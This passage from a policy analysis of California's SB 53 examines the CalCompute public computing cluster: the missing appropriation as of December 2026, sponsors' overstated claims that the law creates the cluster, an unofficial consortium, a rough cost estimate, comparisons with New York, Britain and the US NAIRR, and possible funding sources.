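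The law's most consequential gap is that it leaves the choice of users to the report. The Legislature approved a public resource without deciding whether it was mainly for academic science, startups, safety research or public agencies. Which of these groups comes first is a political judgement, and the law could have set some priorities, even though experts are better at designing an application process and quotas are hard to set before the cluster's size is known. Without priorities in the law, the heavy users that Gelles and colleagues worried about will have good reason to press for rules that suit them.

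Legislators don't appear to have debated any of this. At a September hearing, Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly privacy committee's chair, said CalCompute was "the one piece that we should all agree on", because cheaper access to compute would bring more competition. Olle told the same hearing that compute was the most important factor in AI innovation. Nobody mentioned the CSET survey, whose respondents had disagreed. Olle also compared Stanford's 300 specialised chips with Microsoft's 1.8 million, a ratio of one to 6,000 that has the same flaw as the Judiciary Committee's comparison of Stanford with Meta.

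Legislative staff did not examine the CalCompute section closely either. The Assembly privacy committee's July analysis restates its provisions and the argument from scarcity, and staff reprinted that passage almost word for word in September. The section seems to have received less scrutiny than the safety rules because it was widely agreed on.

### "Creates CalCompute"

SB 53 provides only for a plan for CalCompute, and only once there is money for the plan. *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), published on the day of the signing by Economic Security Project, the parent of Olle's organisation, wrongly announced a law "that creates CalCompute, a public computing infrastructure". Its subheading also wrongly said that the law established a public option for cloud computing.

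The sponsors knew the difference between establishing a consortium and creating the cluster itself. In March and July, Olle told legislators that the bill would establish a consortium to develop the cluster. In a letter of 7 August, supporters were more precise, describing a consortium "to develop recommendations". But at a hearing in September, Olle said that CalCompute "would establish a publicly owned and operated compute cloud", and Wiener said, "we are creating CalCompute".

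Official summaries were also unclear about whether the framework depended on an appropriation. The Assembly floor analysis correctly states near the top that it does, but two pages later describes a consortium "to create a public computing cluster". The final Senate floor analysis doesn't mention the condition. Legislators did have warning, since the condition was in the bill and in several committee analyses, but someone who followed the hearings and the press releases could easily have concluded that California had decided to build a cluster.

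*The Road to CalCompute*, a web page from the UC CalCompute Coalition, is more accurate. It lists three things that must happen before anyone can build the cluster: the Legislature appropriates money, the appointing authorities fill all 14 seats, and the consortium delivers its report. The coalition says it is nominating candidates for the seats. After all three, the Legislature or UC would still have to decide to build the cluster and find the money for it. The law fixes the report's due date at 1 January 2027, so every month without an appropriation leaves the consortium less time to write it.

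## Cost, funding and the missing appropriation, to December 2026

CalCompute almost certainly had no state money as of early December 2026, and without it the CalCompute section of SB 53 has no legal force. Subdivision (k) of that section, 11546.8, makes it "operative only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure". SB 53 did not include an appropriation, and the California Legislature's published text of the bill is labeled "Appropriation: NO".

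The funding condition covers the whole section, including the part that establishes the consortium. Until the Legislature provides money, nobody has a duty to appoint members, and GovOps breaks no law if 1 January 2027 passes without a report. But the deadline is fixed, so if money arrived in July 2027, the consortium would be established six months after its report was due, and the section has no provision for that. The Legislature could set a new date in the same bill. If it didn't, GovOps would probably file late, since California courts usually read such deadlines as instructions to be prompt, not as limits on an agency's power to act.

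Subdivision (k) is otherwise easy to satisfy. It sets no minimum amount, and "other measure" allows the money to come from an ordinary bill at any time of year. The money only has to be for the purposes of the section, which are to plan a cluster, so legislators could fund the report without committing to build anything.

### The 2026–27 budget

The Senate budget subcommittee that covers GovOps considered one SB 53 request on 23 April 2026. The governor asked for one permanent position at the Department of Technology, plus $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026). The department must review every year whether the law's definitions of frontier models and developers still fit the technology. Its first report is due on 1 January 2027, the same day as the CalCompute framework. Committee staff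 recommended approving the request. The agenda also lists three requests for GovOps itself, none for CalCompute.

The governor revises his budget proposal each May. Daniel Romo, who directs an independent group working on CalCompute, said the state left the project out at that stage, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). He may have meant that the administration removed the project or that it never included it. The April agenda makes the second reading more likely.

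The California Legislature had another chance to fund CalCompute in its *Assembly Bill No. 113* (2026), a long list of budget changes that passed both houses on 1 September. The bill amends one GovOps item, worth $17 million, but all of that money goes to six earmarks for outside organisations, such as $6 million for the Inland Empire Community Foundation. It also changes several UC items, the other natural place for CalCompute money. Those items probably don't fund the project either, because GovOps was still proposing a new way to fund it in November, and Romo, writing in December, mentions no rescue after May.

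The state's finances explain only part of this. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) says that the final deal cut the operating deficit projected for 2029–30 to $8.4 billion, from $23 billion in the governor's January proposal. The remaining deficit is a good reason to hesitate over a cluster, which would need money every year, but it hardly justifies not paying for a report. Judging by the Department of Technology's request, the consortium's work would cost perhaps $1 million or $2 million, far less than the earmarks in that single GovOps item. Legislators may have expected a plan to lead to a much larger request, but more likely nobody with influence over the budget made the work a priority.

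### A consortium that nobody appointed

California's register of reports owed to the Legislature lists the CalCompute framework as due on 1 January 2027 and does not mention the appropriation (*Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*). As of 7 August 2026, the register showed no filing. In May, the UC CalCompute Coalition said on its website that the state had not appointed the consortium.

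The coalition is an advocacy group, not a state body. It campaigns for the appropriation, proposes candidates for the 14 seats and does its own research on the seven subjects the official report must cover. Despite the "UC" in its name, it describes itself as an "independent, community-led effort".

Romo told StateScoop that after the May budget decision, an "independent community group" already working with GovOps decided to form the consortium itself, and "GovOps gave us their blessing". The resulting 2026 CalCompute Consortium uses the coalition's web address. It includes researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford HAI, and people from Empire AI, New York's public computing project. It expects to publish a report by 1 January.

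The names are easy to confuse. A nonprofit that calls itself CalCompute, and seems to be part of the same campaign, has asked for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund to research a framework report that it describes as "due to the California legislature". The group states in its appeal that it isn't a government agency. But the only report the law mentions is the official consortium's, and GovOps' approval can't substitute for the appointments the law requires.

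An unofficial report could still be useful. Romo says it will map which institutions and communities have computing capacity, which lack it and how they might share it, and he wants to keep the map up to date. That would improve on the statutory consortium, which has to dissolve once it reports. Empire AI's participants can contribute experience of setting up a public cluster, which most Californians involved don't have. But the unions have no guaranteed seats in Romo's group, and legislators should be careful with any cost estimate from people lobbying for the money.

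### What a cluster might cost

SB 53 does not say how much CalCompute would cost. It requires the consortium to estimate the cost of building and maintaining the cluster, so the missing appropriation has also delayed the official estimate. GovOps expected to need contract workers for the plan, and their cost is separate from the cluster's. The UC CalCompute Coalition's own study of cost and funding was still "in progress" in May 2026, according to the coalition's *Coalition Research* page, which gave no figure.

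A rough budget is possible, though. Suppose UC bought 5,000 Nvidia H100s, nearly five times the number of GPUs in CENIC AIR, and put them in a building it already had. The prices below are round assumptions based on the 2025 market, not supplier quotes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, networking and storage | $50,000 per GPU, replaced after five years | $50 million |
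| Electricity, including cooling | 1.66 kilowatts per GPU at full load, 20 cents per kilowatt-hour | $14.5 million |
| Maintenance, spare parts and software | 5 percent of the purchase price | $12.5 million |
| Staff | 40 people at $200,000 each, including benefits | $8 million |
| **Total** | | **$85 million** |

The state would need $250 million up front and $35 million a year, or $425 million over five years. A new building would add to this, possibly by a lot. Newer chips cost more each but do more work, so the same money would buy fewer GPUs but a more powerful cluster.

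$85 million is about 0.02 percent of the $351.7 billion in state spending that the Assembly Budget Committee reports for 2026–27. It would not buy enough computing power to compete with frontier developers. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, all 5,000 GPUs would need about 19 months to reach SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations, and no one else could use them during that time.

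The estimate also gives little evidence that owning is cheaper than renting. If the GPUs were busy 80 percent of the time, each hour of use would cost about $2.43, within the range of roughly $2 to $3 that specialist cloud companies charged for an H100 in 2025. If they were busy only 40 percent of the time, the cost would double to about $4.85. The case for an owned platform therefore has to rest mainly on control, privacy and reliable access. It also depends on the staff who help people use the machines, so cutting those staff would be a poor way to save money.

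### What other governments have bought

New York's Empire AI is the closest model. In a January 2025 commentary for CalMatters, Natalie Foster described it as a $400 million initiative run through a consortium of universities. When New York announced the project in 2024, the state was to provide up to $275 million, with the universities and private donors providing the rest. The total is close to the five-year figure above. New York also decided early who would fund and run the project, while California has left both decisions to a consortium that has not been formed.

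Britain's AI Research Resource is larger. Its main machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million, or roughly $55,000 per chip, so the $50,000 assumption seems about right. The national government pays and sets priorities, while universities host the machines, so the resource's funding depends on national politics. In August 2024 a new government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had promised for the resource, saying the money had never been in the budget. A few months later the same government announced plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

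The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) costs far less because it mostly matches researchers with computing time that federal agencies and companies contribute. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads its new operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. Hoke (2026), in *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, reports that the National Science Foundation awarded UC San Diego nearly $60 million for that centre and a national data platform. The platform accounts for $24.5 million of this, which leaves about $35 million for the operations centre. The current NAIRR is a small part of the full national resource that a federal task force proposed in 2023, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years.

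NAIRR is a good argument for starting small in California. The state already has a supercomputer centre that runs machines for other campuses and now coordinates access nationwide. A state office that allocated existing capacity would cost a fraction of $85 million a year. But it would not meet SB 53's requirement for an owned platform, and companies could stop lending it computing time.

### Who could pay

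The General Fund, the state's main account for tax revenue, is the simplest source and comes with the fewest conditions, but CalCompute would face the most competition there. The Legislative Analyst's Office opposed even the $4 million a year that the governor wanted for the California Education Learning Lab, a grant programme, partly because of projected deficits. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next budget will come from a governor who did not sign SB 53.

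Colleges' own plans could compete for the same money, starting with the community colleges' $21 million request for an AI network. UC may still want to host CalCompute but is already looking at alternatives. *Why some California colleges are creating their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that UC is considering a project similar to the community colleges' but has made no formal proposal. UC also announced a new deal with OpenAI in November. According to the UC Academic Senate's April minutes, campus technology chiefs were weighing CalCompute against a regional consortium with federal funding.

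Subdivision (j) allows UC to accept private donations if CalCompute is established there. Donations can't start the project, because (j) is in the same inoperative section and a gift is not an appropriation. UC can accept gifts for a cluster of its own without SB 53. Private money would be most useful for the initial $250 million, since donors like to pay for machines but rarely for electricity. If donors gave UC all the GPUs in the example, the state would still need $35 million a year to run them.

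The most likely donors are the companies that a public cluster is meant to provide an alternative to, as the Future of Life Institute warned in 2024. A donor could gain influence even without a board seat, because free chips from one manufacturer would tie researchers to its software, and free cloud credits would train students on one company's service. SB 53 sets no limits on donors, so every gift and its conditions should at least be published.

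User fees could cover a small part of the cost. A fee that covered the full cost would be about what commercial clouds charge, so the small colleges and community groups that CalCompute is meant for would be no better off. Startups with investors could pay that fee while academics paid little or nothing. But the more the cluster relied on paying customers, the more reason its managers would have to favour them.

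Bonds are a worse fit because the state usually repays them over decades, while GPUs are out of date in about five years. Taxpayers could still be paying for the first chips after UC had replaced them several times. Borrowing makes more sense for a building and its power supply, but it would not normally cover staff or electricity. UC lobbied in 2026 for SB 895, a research bond bill, as the University of California's *UC leaders, faculty and students urge lawmakers to fully fund the University* describes. A research bond could pay for CalCompute only if its terms covered computing equipment.

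GovOps proposed a different source of funding in a report on AI safety law on 16 November 2026. According to StateScoop, the report calls for a publicly owned CalCompute where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. It would be funded by a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, which will check their systems. Because the surcharge would be compulsory, it would give developers much less influence than a donation would.

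How much a surcharge could raise is unclear. For a 10 percent surcharge to cover the running costs in the example, developers would have to spend $350 million a year on verification, and $850 million for it to cover everything. The verification market barely exists yet. SB 813, the 2026 law behind it, gives GovOps until 1 January 2028 to certify the verification organisations, according to The Next Web (2026), although Newsom has told agencies to speed this up. The surcharge proposal doesn't seem to be a top priority for him. The summary of the report's recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) covers safety standards, emergency shutdowns and limits on AI that improves itself, but not CalCompute.

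The surcharge would also affect the cluster's purpose. California's constitution treats most compulsory state charges as taxes, which need a two-thirds vote in each house, but exempts charges that cover the reasonable costs of regulation. The surcharge might qualify for this exemption if the cluster tested frontier models, but probably not if it mainly helped biologists, startups and community colleges. GovOps' plan would therefore push CalCompute back towards the safety research that the Legislature dropped as its main purpose in August 2024. Romo supports the recommendations, but told StateScoop that safety oversight was "such a small aspect" of what communities needed.
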